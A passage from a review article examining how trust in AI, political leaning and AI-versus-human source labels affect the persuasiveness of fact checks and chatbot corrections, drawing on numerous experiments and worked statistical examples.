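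Trust in AI did not significantly change the accuracy figure's effect on belief. This is the article's only test of whether trust moderates the effect of a randomly assigned treatment on belief. However, among people who trusted AI more, the higher figure led to a larger reduction in suspicion that the system was biased.

An invented figure changed people's belief in a claim about crime, so a company that exaggerates its system's accuracy might also increase over-reliance, in which people follow an AI's wrong answers. That risk can't be measured from this experiment because its only correction was right.

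### Distrust as a reason to dismiss a correction

Study 2 also found an interaction between trust in AI and stance (−0.11, P = 0.001). Belief in the claim followed stance much more closely among people who trusted AI less. Each point of stance went with 0.42 points more belief among people one standard deviation below the average trust score, and 0.13 points more among people one standard deviation above it.

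On this explanation, distrust of AI gives people a reason to dismiss a correction they dislike. Suppose Ana and Ben both support gun control and like the claim about Kentucky. Ben distrusts AI, so he can tell himself the correction is probably wrong. Ana doesn't distrust AI, so she lacks that excuse and gives up the claim more readily.

The table shows what the two slopes imply for belief after the correction. Ana and Ben are assumed to believe the claim equally if both have an average stance, because Amaddio and colleagues found no significant overall relation between trust and belief.

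| | Opponent of gun control (stance 2 points below average) | Average stance | Supporter of gun control (stance 2 points above average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust in AI (Ben) | −1.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| High trust in AI (Ana) | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The right-hand column fits the explanation, since Ben still leans toward believing the claim and Ana leans against it. But if they both opposed gun control, Ana would believe the false claim more than Ben, by about 0.6 points. Opponents of gun control had no reason to dismiss this correction, and if anything, trusting its source should have made them believe the claim less. Something other than convenient distrust must be weakening the link between politics and belief among people who trust AI.

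Careless answering is one possible explanation. People who click through a survey without reading it give answers that are only weakly related to each other, so the slope would be flatter among people who reported high trust in AI if that group included more careless respondents. General trustfulness could also contribute, if people who trust AI tend to believe whatever they read, including a claim that conflicts with their politics.

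### How robust the trust result is

The interaction between trust and stance was strong when the researchers measured stance by political ideology alone, but not when they measured it by attitudes to gun laws alone. This fits poorly with the idea that people dismiss corrections they dislike, because attitudes to gun laws should better predict who dislikes this correction. The interaction between stated accuracy and stance was similar for both measures. The researchers asked about ideology at the end, after the correction, but one statement about Kentucky is unlikely to have changed anyone's ideology.

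The wording of the accuracy statement mattered too. The first 250 or so participants read only the percentage. For later participants, the researchers tried to strengthen the contrast by also calling the 97% system "industry-leading" and the 67% system a "prototype". The interaction between trust and stance was significant with both wordings but stronger with the longer one. The overall relation between trust and belief also differed between the wordings by 0.51 points of belief per point of trust, which is larger than any of the stance slopes. The article doesn't report the relation for each wording separately, so the table above may average over two quite different patterns.

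Amaddio and colleagues had no prediction about wording and did not try to explain these differences. They used the wordings at different times, so the differences could instead be due to a change in who took part.

The study also used only one false claim, which suited liberal politics, so it is impossible to separate disliking the correction from being liberal. A second false claim that suited conservative politics, for instance that rising gun ownership had cut crime, would have helped. If distrust of AI gives people grounds to dismiss unwelcome corrections, conservatives who distrust AI should be the ones who keep believing the second claim.

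### What a group without a correction would add

Amaddio and colleagues did not include a group that saw no correction, because they wanted to compare two levels of accuracy. For comparison, they cite their earlier studies, in which about 1,500 people read the misinformation without a correction and attitudes to gun control correlated with belief at 0.44. In Study 2, the correlation was 0.34 for the system described as 67% accurate and 0.23 for the one described as 97% accurate. The correction therefore probably weakened the link between attitudes and belief, although the samples differ.

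This benchmark doesn't separate people by their trust in AI. Suppose that without the correction, each additional point of stance was associated with 0.55 points more belief among people who distrust AI and 0.26 points more among people who trust it. The correction would then have reduced both slopes by 0.13, regardless of trust. To rule this out, researchers would have to show the correction to only some participants and test whether it weakens the influence of stance more among those who trust AI.

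Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did have control groups, though they studied conversations instead of short corrections. Participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it with an AI that argued against it, while others talked with an AI about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Before these conversations, everyone rated how much they generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 to 7.

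Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the conversation reduced belief by 2.1 points more, on a 100-point scale, for each additional point of trust in AI (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.0). This analysis was unplanned, but the estimate did not differ detectably between the experiments. The effect of a correction can therefore depend on trust in AI, but the conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

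The AI seems to have persuaded people mostly through its arguments, since the effect fell substantially when Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade people without facts or reasoning. Someone who distrusts AI can still recognize a good argument. The Kentucky correction gave readers one fact that they could not check, so trust in the source may matter more there, but neither article tests this.

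### Motivated reasoning or Bayesian updating

Amaddio and colleagues discuss two explanations for why belief followed stance. In motivated reasoning, people distort their judgement toward the conclusion they want. For example, a supporter of gun control who is uncomfortable losing a useful fact may look for faults in the fact checker. In Bayesian updating, people have no preferred answer and combine what they already believe with new evidence, giving more weight to more reliable evidence. They may know more about guns than about an unfamiliar AI system, and so judge the system by what they know about guns.

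The Bayesian explanation can produce the same pattern as the accuracy experiment. For a system that is equally accurate on true and false claims, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true after the system has called it false:

new odds = old odds × (1 − accuracy) / accuracy

Take one person who thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true and another who thinks it is 20% likely.

| Belief before the verdict | After a "false" verdict, 67% accurate | After a "false" verdict, 97% accurate |
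|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 11% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

The gap between the two people's beliefs starts at 60 points. It falls to 55 after a verdict from the less accurate system and to 10 after one from the more accurate system. Prior belief matters much less when accuracy is high, even though neither person is biased. A weaker link between stance and belief at 97% accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence of motivated reasoning. In Study 2, the link weakened by only about a third, far less than in this example. We would expect this smaller change if many people doubted the 97% figure.

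The same calculation applies to opinions of the fact checker. After the verdict from the 67% system, the first person should put the chance that it got this claim right at 34%, and the second should put it at 89%. In Study 2, liberal supporters of gun control rated the system as less reliable than conservative opponents did, and the difference was larger for the 67% system than for the 97% system. Amaddio and colleagues describe this as people discrediting a source that contradicts them, but they accept that it could be Bayesian. They don't treat either interaction as proof of one explanation over the other.

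Neither Bayesian updating nor motivated reasoning explains the left-hand column of the trust table. If people update as Bayesians, opponents of gun control who trust AI should believe the claim less than opponents who distrust it. The same is true if they are motivated reasoners, because they would be glad to hear that the claim is false.

To separate the two explanations, a study needs a message that a Bayesian would learn nothing from. In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020), about 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers, including one on gun reform and homicides. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message that the true answer was above or below that number, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they considered both directions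 equally likely, they should have learned nothing about the source from the message. They still thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. Motivated reasoning therefore moderately affects how people judge sources on political questions. Nobody appears to have used this design with a source described as an AI, which would show whether people who distrust AI are more prone to motivated reasoning.

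### Attitudes toward machines and prior opinion in judging news

Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, also looked at views of AI together with prior opinion. They recruited 477 people to read a short article for or against gender-neutral language in German. The byline, assigned at random, named either a human journalist or a news algorithm, though a person had written both articles. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the article was, then how far they agreed that machines work objectively, accurately and without bias or error.

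The main analyses cover the 394 people who had an opinion on the issue. They rated articles they agreed with about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. The byline made no difference on average, but for each additional point in people's belief that machines are objective and accurate, the rating of the algorithm's article rose 0.22 points relative to the journalist's.

Wischnewski and Krämer also conclude that people trusted the human author more once the model included their views of machines. This is a misreading of the coefficient, which describes a person who scores zero on a scale that starts at 1. The model's actual prediction is

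human advantage = 0.95 − 0.22 × belief in machines

At the average score of 3.79, the human author's advantage is only about 0.1 points.

The test closest to the one in the gun control study is whether views of machines changed the byline's effect differently for welcome and unwelcome articles. The estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.21), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3. This null result is too imprecise to count against Amaddio and colleagues. Participants also answered the questions about machines after reading the article, which could have changed their answers.

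In the 2022 experiment, the algorithm byline made people less inclined to overrate articles they agreed with. Wischnewski and Krämer repeated the test in *Does Polarizing News Become Less Polarizing When Written by an AI?* (2024), with 508 new participants and a preregistered analysis, but the interaction between byline and agreement was not significant. It appeared only in an unplanned analysis that accounted for how strongly people felt about the issue.

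The later experiment may also help explain the odd half of the gun control result. People with a better opinion of algorithms found the article more credible whether its byline named a human or a machine, and Wischnewski and Krämer speculate that they are more trusting in general. If the same is true of people who trust AI, conservatives among them may have believed the Kentucky claim more readily before the fact checker appeared.

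## Telling readers that a correction comes from AI

People who trust AI may simply trust most of what they read. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same correction and randomly varying its source label. If attitudes toward AI matter, the label should change the correction's effect, especially among people with strong views about AI. In most of these experiments, an AI label made little difference to belief on average. In two experiments with chatbots, however, people changed their minds more when the researchers presented the chatbot as a human. Few researchers have tested whether the label's effect depends on the reader's view of AI, and their results are mixed.

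### What a label can reveal

Suppose Ana and Ben both read a correction of a false claim. The table shows three hypothetical patterns. Each number is how many percentage points belief in the claim fell.

| | Ana, human label | Ana, AI label | Ben, human label | Ben, AI label | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the content matters | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Views of AI matter | 10 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
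| General trust matters | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The label has no average effect in any row, provided that there are as many people like Ana as people like Ben. An experiment that shows only that AI and human labels work equally well therefore can't rule out the middle row, in which the AI label makes Ana follow the correction more and Ben follow it less. Researchers have to estimate the label's effect at different attitudes:

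effect of AI label = c + d × (attitude − average attitude)

c is the average effect of the label, and d is the interaction between the label and attitude. In the middle row, the label adds 4 points for Ana and subtracts 4 for Ben, so c is zero but d is not.

The human label also distinguishes the middle row from the bottom one. If everyone knows that the correction comes from an AI, Ana moves 14 points and Ben moves 6 in both rows. But in the bottom row, Ana responds just as strongly to a correction from a human. Amaddio and colleagues could not tell these patterns apart because they attributed every correction to an automated system. DeVerna and colleagues did include human fact checks, but these differed from ChatGPT's in content as well as source.

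### Fact checks labeled as AI-assisted

Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, showed 3,978 people fact checks about politicians in three online experiments. They described the fact checks as either human or AI-assisted. The AI versions represented either an AI writing the whole fact check or an AI automatically finding one that a person wrote.

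The fact checks improved discernment even among people who had no positive attitude toward AI beforehand. This is good evidence against the idea that only people who like AI benefit from its fact checks, but weaker evidence that attitude makes no difference. People without a positive attitude include the indifferent as well as the hostile, and the effect can be smaller among them without disappearing, as with Ben, who still moves 6 points in the middle row. The retrieval arrangement may also be a weak test of whether attitude matters, since someone who dislikes AI might not mind it finding a verdict that a journalist wrote.

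In some comparisons, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact check when they knew AI was involved, although the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that AI fact checks worked mostly on progressives. Neither kind of fact check changed how people felt about the politicians or how competent they thought the politicians were.

### The machine heuristic

People who use the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut, judge a message by what they believe about machines in general. In *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a positive version, the belief that AI is objective, accurate and unbiased, from a negative version, the belief that it is too mechanical for tasks that need human judgement. Both beliefs are narrower than a general attitude toward AI and more relevant to fact checks. Wischnewski and Krämer's question about whether machines work without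 bias or error measures the positive version.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, tested whether the two beliefs offset each other. They showed 291 US adults six headlines in simulated social media posts, with fact checks attributed to either an AI or human fact-checkers. Some fact checks cited information that contradicted the post, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no explanation.

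Participants trusted the AI and human fact-checkers about equally. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants assumed AI was objective and accurate but distrusted it for lacking human judgement. Both beliefs predicted trust, and their effects offset each other. People understood fact checks that cited evidence better than those about wording, but the ones citing evidence were more likely to prompt the negative belief. Sundar, one of the researchers, told McVerry that people consider AI good at spotting telltale language but think humans are better at comparing several sources. A platform that gives users a clearer explanation could therefore also make them doubt the AI's judgement.

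Liao argues that this offsetting explains why experiments that only compare average trust in AI and human fact-checkers get inconsistent results. But opposing views can offset each other either within each reader or between readers. If every reader thinks AI is both impartial and shallow, the label leaves each reader's trust about the same, as in the top row of the table. If Ana thinks AI is impartial and Ben thinks it is shallow, the label raises Ana's trust and lowers Ben's, as in the middle row, which makes Ana more likely than Ben to believe the AI's mistakes.

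This experiment can't distinguish between the two cases. The fact checks themselves prompted the heuristics it examined, so those heuristics are partly effects of the label and can't measure prior attitude. The experiment's outcome measure was trust in the fact-checker, which is a poor guide to what people believe afterward. The finding of equal trust is also imprecise. With 291 people split between two sources, the difference in trust has a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations, so a 95% confidence interval around zero would extend 0.23 standard deviations in each direction, wide enough to include a small preference for either source.

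Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, come closer to testing the middle row. They assigned 480 people to fact checks from a human, an AI or the two working together. The fact checks covered health or social topics and relied on facts or logic. People who saw an AI fact check, with or without human involvement, were more inclined to apply the machine heuristic. Yet participants rated purely AI fact checks lower in quality than human ones and reported more negative attitudes. Collaboration between human and AI raised perceived quality.

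These results seem to conflict, because people who think of a fact-checker as objective should rate its work more highly. One explanation is that the AI label may raise ratings by making people think of objectivity, but lower them more for another reason, such as doubts about whether a machine understands the topic.

Algorithm appreciation, a favourable view of judgements made by algorithms, affected how strongly an AI fact check prompted the machine heuristic and how strongly that heuristic then changed perceived quality. Readers' prior views therefore seem to influence how they react to an AI label. But this result concerns their opinion of the fact check, and it may not carry over to what they believe. The study also had only about 40 people in each of its 12 combinations of source, topic and method, so an estimated interaction could easily be much too large.

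*Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) reports a result that fits the middle row less well. In the experiment, 526 people saw a political influencer's attack on a news outlet, followed by a fact check from a human or an AI. Attributing the fact check to AI made it no more effective, even among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic. If views of AI worked as they do in the middle row, these people should have responded better to the AI label. Whether participants had the same political identity as the influencer mattered more. It affected how accurate they thought the post was, how credible they found the fact-checker and whether they intended to share the post.

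A label experiment compares two sources, so readers' views of human fact-checkers matter too. Lan and colleagues studied 506 people who read news containing a conspiracy theory, and varied whether an AI or a human had written the article and whether an AI or a human had checked it. They also measured conspiratorial orientation, a general suspicion that powerful people hide their real intentions. Among people high in this suspicion, an AI fact-checker could increase the intention to act against the misinformation, because it prompted the positive machine heuristic. Lan and colleagues suggest these people are mainly suspicious of humans. A reader could dislike AI and still prefer it to a journalist, so a questionnaire about AI alone may be a poor predictor of a label's effect.

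### Labels on policy messages

The EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels make people harder to persuade. In 2024, the researchers had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

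The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average. The shift was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger). The shifts with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.1 points. Compared with a human label, an AI label might therefore reduce a message's effect by up to about 30%, but the reduction is probably much smaller.

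Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief can't explain this result. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded the rest, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.8 points, though the confidence interval still included zero. The exclusions depended on what people reported after seeing the label, and they removed 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

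They also tested whether the label's effect depended on political party, knowledge of the policy, experience with AI tools, education or age. None of these is an attitude toward AI. Experience comes closest, but someone who uses a chatbot every day at work may still resent it. The tests were also imprecise. The average difference between the AI and human labels has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and this roughly doubles, to about 1.9, when comparing the label's effect between two groups of equal size. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it were larger than 5 points, which is over half of the whole message's effect.

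Age was the only factor that appeared to change the label's effect. Among older participants, the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.1 points relative to the human label (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.8). If they made up about half the sample, the AI label must have increased persuasion by about 1 point among younger participants to produce the overall average. Opposite effects in different groups can therefore partly cancel out in an experiment that detects no average effect. Attitudes toward AI don't obviously explain the age difference, since the Australian survey found that adults over 60 were less fearful or negative about AI than younger adults.

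Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies so that participants would be open to persuasion. Amaddio and colleagues suggested that distrust of AI gives people an excuse to reject a correction they dislike. Someone with no firm view on importing medicines has little need for an excuse, so the AI label might matter more for claims about guns or elections.

### Trust in AI and conversations about conspiracy theories

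A conversation with a chatbot contains far more argument than a short fact check. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. They knew they were talking with an AI, and the study used the same kind of control group as *Just the Facts*. The conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted the first study's participants again two months later, and the effect was still there.

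The researchers measured trust in generative AI before the conversation, then tested whether the effect varied with that trust and with many other characteristics, including age, education, politics, and religiosity. People with more trust in AI or in institutions were more persuaded. No other characteristic consistently made a difference, including how much people knew about AI or used it, which suggests that the measure of experience in the labeling experiment was a poor substitute for trust.

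This is some of the better evidence that trust in AI moderates the treatment effect, because the model allowed other characteristics to moderate it too. But it doesn't show that people were responding to the source. The result for institutional trust suggests that some people are more open to correction from anyone, as in the bottom row of the table. The model can't fully separate the two kinds of trust, because the researchers measured institutional trust only in the second study and only after the conversation, which could have changed it.

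Belief still fell among people with little trust in AI. Costello and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies with people's characteristics. Among people with minimal trust in AI, the estimated fall ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8. Rand told Nieman Lab, in *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), that the conversation "still works even for people who strongly distrust AI."

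The conversation may also change what people think of AI. In a supplementary sample of 101 people, trust in AI rose by almost half a standard deviation after the chatbot argued against their beliefs. The sample had no control group, so taking part in the survey could have contributed to the rise. Even so, the result is another reason to measure trust before the conversation.

### When people think the chatbot is human

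In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source mattered by describing the same chatbot as either an AI or an "expert". Their 955 participants held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor instructing the chatbot to write more like a human made a significant difference.

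Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, of about 518,000 to 1 in favour of a model without label or style. But that model leaves out six terms at once (label, style and four interactions), so the evidence against an effect of the label alone could be quite modest. A factor of about 9 for each term would multiply to roughly 518,000.

The label was also weak, because "expert" only implies a human. When the researchers asked participants in the expert group for comments at the end, 45% clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the researchers still found no difference between the groups when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their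 original belief. The article doesn't report whether trust in AI changed the label's effect, so people like Ana and people like Ben may have moved in opposite directions.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and got a different result. The researchers recruited 554 people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and held a conspiracy belief about the disease. Some talked with Claude Sonnet 4 knowing it was an AI. Others believed it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make it seem human. Belief fell by 13.8 points relative to the control group under the human label and by 7.9 points under the AI label. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less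 judged by a machine.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the most easily persuaded people in the human-label group. But the exclusions probably don't explain the whole gap. About 180 people remained in that group, so if the 87 had responded only as much as the AI-label group did, including them would reduce the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. The gap would disappear only if those 87 people's belief in the conspiracy theory had risen by about 4 points relative to the control group.

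Participants rated the partner they believed was human as more neutral than the AI, although the same model wrote the messages for both under the same instructions. In the statistical analysis, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and changing their minds may have led some of them to see their partner as fair.

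The same problem affects the study's evidence on attitudes. Among people who knew they were talking with an AI, belief in the machine heuristic correlated at 0.33 with belief change. The researchers scored agreement with the heuristic afterward, using items such as trusting AI more than humans when discussing one's beliefs, and they acknowledge that participants may have rated the AI lower because it argued against them. The correlation also doesn't show whether the same people would have responded just as well to a human.

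Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI on health, where the stakes are personal, and that opinion of chatbots had worsened by the time they collected their data. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), Goel also found an advantage for a human label, outside a purely medical setting. She had ChatGPT argue against false beliefs linked to either US party and told participants that they were talking with a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. The conversations reduced certainty in the false beliefs under all three labels, but only the expert label made the reduction larger. The expert's apparent authority may explain this, whereas in the COVID-19 experiment even a student outperformed the AI.

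### Strong content or cancelling attitudes

There are two main explanations for why AI labels so often make no difference on average. People may respond mainly to the content of the correction, or some may respond better to a correction labeled as AI and others worse, so the effects cancel out.

The best evidence that content matters comes from experiments that varied the arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that the conversation still worked when they told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when the AI only offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Only removing the counterevidence undermined the effect. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. AI conversations tailored to each person's claim reduced belief more than a simple statement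 that the claim was wrong. Appealing to people's values worked about as well as focusing on information. The strongest believers changed most, though they also had the most room to change.

People sometimes respond differently to the same AI, so content can't be the whole explanation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Warning them beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the change in belief by 28%. Because the warning was randomly assigned, people's view of the source must have affected how far they were persuaded. The warning's effect did not detectably depend on how much they had trusted AI beforehand.

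The cancelling explanation also requires the extra persuasion among people who prefer AI to match the loss among people who prefer humans, so that the average effect is zero. That could happen by coincidence in one sample, but it is less likely across repeated studies with different topics and participants. The explanation implies that AI labels should start to make corrections less persuasive as public opinion of AI worsens. The COVID-19 result fits this prediction, but the change of topic explains it equally well.

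For long, well-argued messages, I think it more likely that content accounts for most of the effect and that readers' attitudes toward AI make a modest difference, which label experiments are too small to measure. I am less sure about short verdicts, because readers have less to go on besides the source. Experiments on short fact checks have mostly measured what people think of the fact-checker, or have had too few participants to detect whether the AI label's effect on belief varies moderately with attitudes toward AI.

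Almost all of this evidence also comes from accurate AI messages. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from the 2024 conspiracy conversations as true, and Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages by hand. In the second of the 2024 conspiracy studies, only 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, too few to show whether the AI could talk people out of a true belief. If people respond mainly to the arguments, disliking AI may give Ben little protection against a convincing but false argument, even when it is labeled as coming from AI.

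## Political leaning and attitudes toward a particular AI system

Researchers who test fact checks nearly always record people's politics, but few ask what people think of AI. Party is a poor guide to attitudes toward AI, so it can't serve as even a rough substitute for asking. In one study, AI fact checks worked better than human ones mainly among progressives, and in another, they worked better among Republicans. These results conflict less than they appear to, and neither is good evidence of how either side feels about AI. A reader may also care less about AI in general than about who built a particular system and which side it seems to be on.

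### Party as a substitute for attitude

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Suppose fact checks move people who are not mainly concerned about AI 10 points more than people who are. The first group includes 50% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats, so the average effect would be only 0.1 points larger for Republicans (10 × 0.01). Any sizeable difference between the parties would have to come from something other than this difference in concern.

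Party differences in attitudes toward AI also change quickly, so a difference found in 2020 may be a poor guide to attitudes in 2026. Mahoning Matters reports that 59% of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI in 2023. The parties then moved in opposite directions until their levels of concern matched, but by May 2026 they differed again. The Washington Times (2026) describes an Axios Harris poll in which Republicans viewed AI companies more favourably than Democrats did, although the two parties' views had been about the same in 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows a similar reversal in confidence that the US government can regulate AI, which probably has as much to do with who is in office as with the technology.

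### AI fact checks among progressives

Shan, Wattal and Thatcher ran two online experiments with 370 social media users in the US and the UK, using news from 2020 and 2022. The University of Colorado announced the results in April 2026 in *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives*, ahead of publication in *MIS Quarterly*. Participants saw true and false posts on topics such as climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. The researchers varied whether an AI, a human or nobody had checked a post, and whether its source had a high or low reputation. Participants rated how believable each post was and said whether they would discuss, comment on or share it.

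AI fact checks reduced belief in false news more than human fact checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the source's reputation. *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking* (Shan, 2024), which includes an earlier version of this work, reports the same advantage for AI among progressives on both belief and engagement. The advantage was larger when the person posting the news had a high reputation.

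The university's announcement gives no effect sizes, and the sample is small for a finding about differences between groups. Three kinds of fact check, two levels of reputation and two political camps make 12 combinations, with about 31 people in each. If each participant saw only one kind of fact-checker and the camps were equal in size, about 62 people in each camp saw each kind. The researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the camps only if the gap between AI and human fact checks was at least about 0.7 standard deviations larger in one camp than in the other, which is a large difference. They could detect a somewhat smaller difference if each person saw several posts.

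Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans because they are familiar and predictable, while progressives may trust the technology. The results fit only the suggestion about progressives. If conservatives trusted humans more, human fact checks should have worked better on them than AI ones, and they did not. The suggestion about progressives is still a guess, because the researchers grouped people by politics rather than by their view of AI.

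### AI fact checks among Republicans

Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, describes a September 2025 experiment with 1,450 participants, all Republicans. They used a simulated Facebook-like site, where they could like, share or comment on 17 invented posts, each endorsing a real statement by Donald Trump. Twelve of the statements were misleading and five were true. Each misleading post had an equal chance of carrying no label or one attributed to independent fact-checkers, other users or AI.

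The table shows how often people engaged with the misleading posts.

| Label | Engagement | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | |
| Independent fact-checkers | 56.5% | −1.0 |
| Other users | 55.4% | −2.1 |
| AI | 55.2% | −2.3 |

The AI label was 1.3 points more effective than the label from independent fact-checkers (P < 0.05) and about as effective as the label from other users. Labels also improved discernment. People engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with false ones when there were no labels, and 4.4 points more often when there were.

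All three labels have small effects, so "best" in the article's title means only the most effective of the three. In a thousand views of a misleading post, about 575 engagements would occur without a label. The AI label would prevent about 23 of them, and the label from independent fact-checkers about 10.

The main analysis leaves out 241 people who engaged with nothing. Hegemann concludes that independent fact-checkers did not influence Republicans at all, but in her full report, *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, the independent fact-checkers' label has a significant effect of −1.5 points once these people are included. It is unclear why the AI label's effect grew from 2.3 to 2.8 points in that version, since adding people who never engage should shrink every effect. The AI label's advantage over the independent fact-checkers'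 label stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 points in all the robustness checks.

### Explaining the conflict

Hegemann found that Republicans responded slightly better to AI than to independent fact-checkers, by 1.3 points, or about 0.03 standard deviations. She recruited no Democrats, so her results can't show that AI labels work better on Republicans than on anyone else. Shan and colleagues found that conservatives responded to the two about equally, but their experiment was too small to detect a difference as slight as Hegemann's. Both results could be right if AI has a tiny advantage among conservatives and a larger one among progressives.

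The experiments also differ in what people were reading. Hegemann's posts all came from the participants' own side and defended its leader. She cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. A human label on such a post may look like an attack by an opponent, which would give AI an advantage even among people who don't much like AI. Other experiments support this explanation. In *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, Moon and Kahlor (2025) found that partisan bias affected a fact check's credibility and acceptance differently when the label named an AI instead of a human. In an experiment with 645 Americans, summarized by the Institute for Public Relations, Chung and colleagues found that AI and crowdsourcing labels reduced partisan motivated reasoning, while a human-expert label did not. Chae and Tewksbury also found that Republicans sometimes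 saw less bias in AI-assisted fact checks. But Shan and colleagues found no clear preference for AI among conservatives on immigration and taxes, which are also partisan subjects.

Timing may account for some of the difference. In a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, which Hegemann set out to revisit, an AI label made Republicans more willing to share false news. Most people had never used a chatbot then, and they probably took "AI" on a fact check to mean an obscure piece of software run by a social media company. By September 2025, they associated the term with something many of them used every day.

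The choice of outcome measure is a weaker explanation, since Shan found the progressive advantage on both belief and engagement. But Hegemann's measure counts any comment as engagement, including one that repeats the fact check to other readers. A label could therefore correct someone's belief while leaving measured engagement unchanged or even raising it.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure attitudes toward AI and toward human fact-checkers, then show supporters of both parties the same posts, some favouring each side. Neither study did this, so neither is evidence that liking AI makes its fact checks more effective.

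### Chatbots built to lean left or right

A system's politics could matter more to a partisan reader than the fact that it is an AI. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study in which people rated AI answers on political issues, found that liberals on average approved of every model except Grok more than conservatives did, although the direction varied by issue. A conservative who distrusts one chatbot but not another may therefore be responding to a real difference between them.

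He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether such differences change the effect of a fact check. They built two chatbots from GPT-5.1 and gave both live web search. The left-leaning bot could search only outlets rated as left-leaning, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning bot could search only outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each bot also had hidden instructions to express the principles of its side. Each reply began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and both bots had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. The researchers did not tell participants that the bots had a political leaning, but participants saw a list of example outlets for each bot, and the citations were blue or red.

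Participants rated their trust in each of eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a bot about it, and rated their trust again. In Study 1, 412 people used both bots in random order, with four headlines per bot. In Study 2, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust per headline.

| Headline and verdict | Bots assigned (Study 1) | Bot chosen (Study 2) |
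|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

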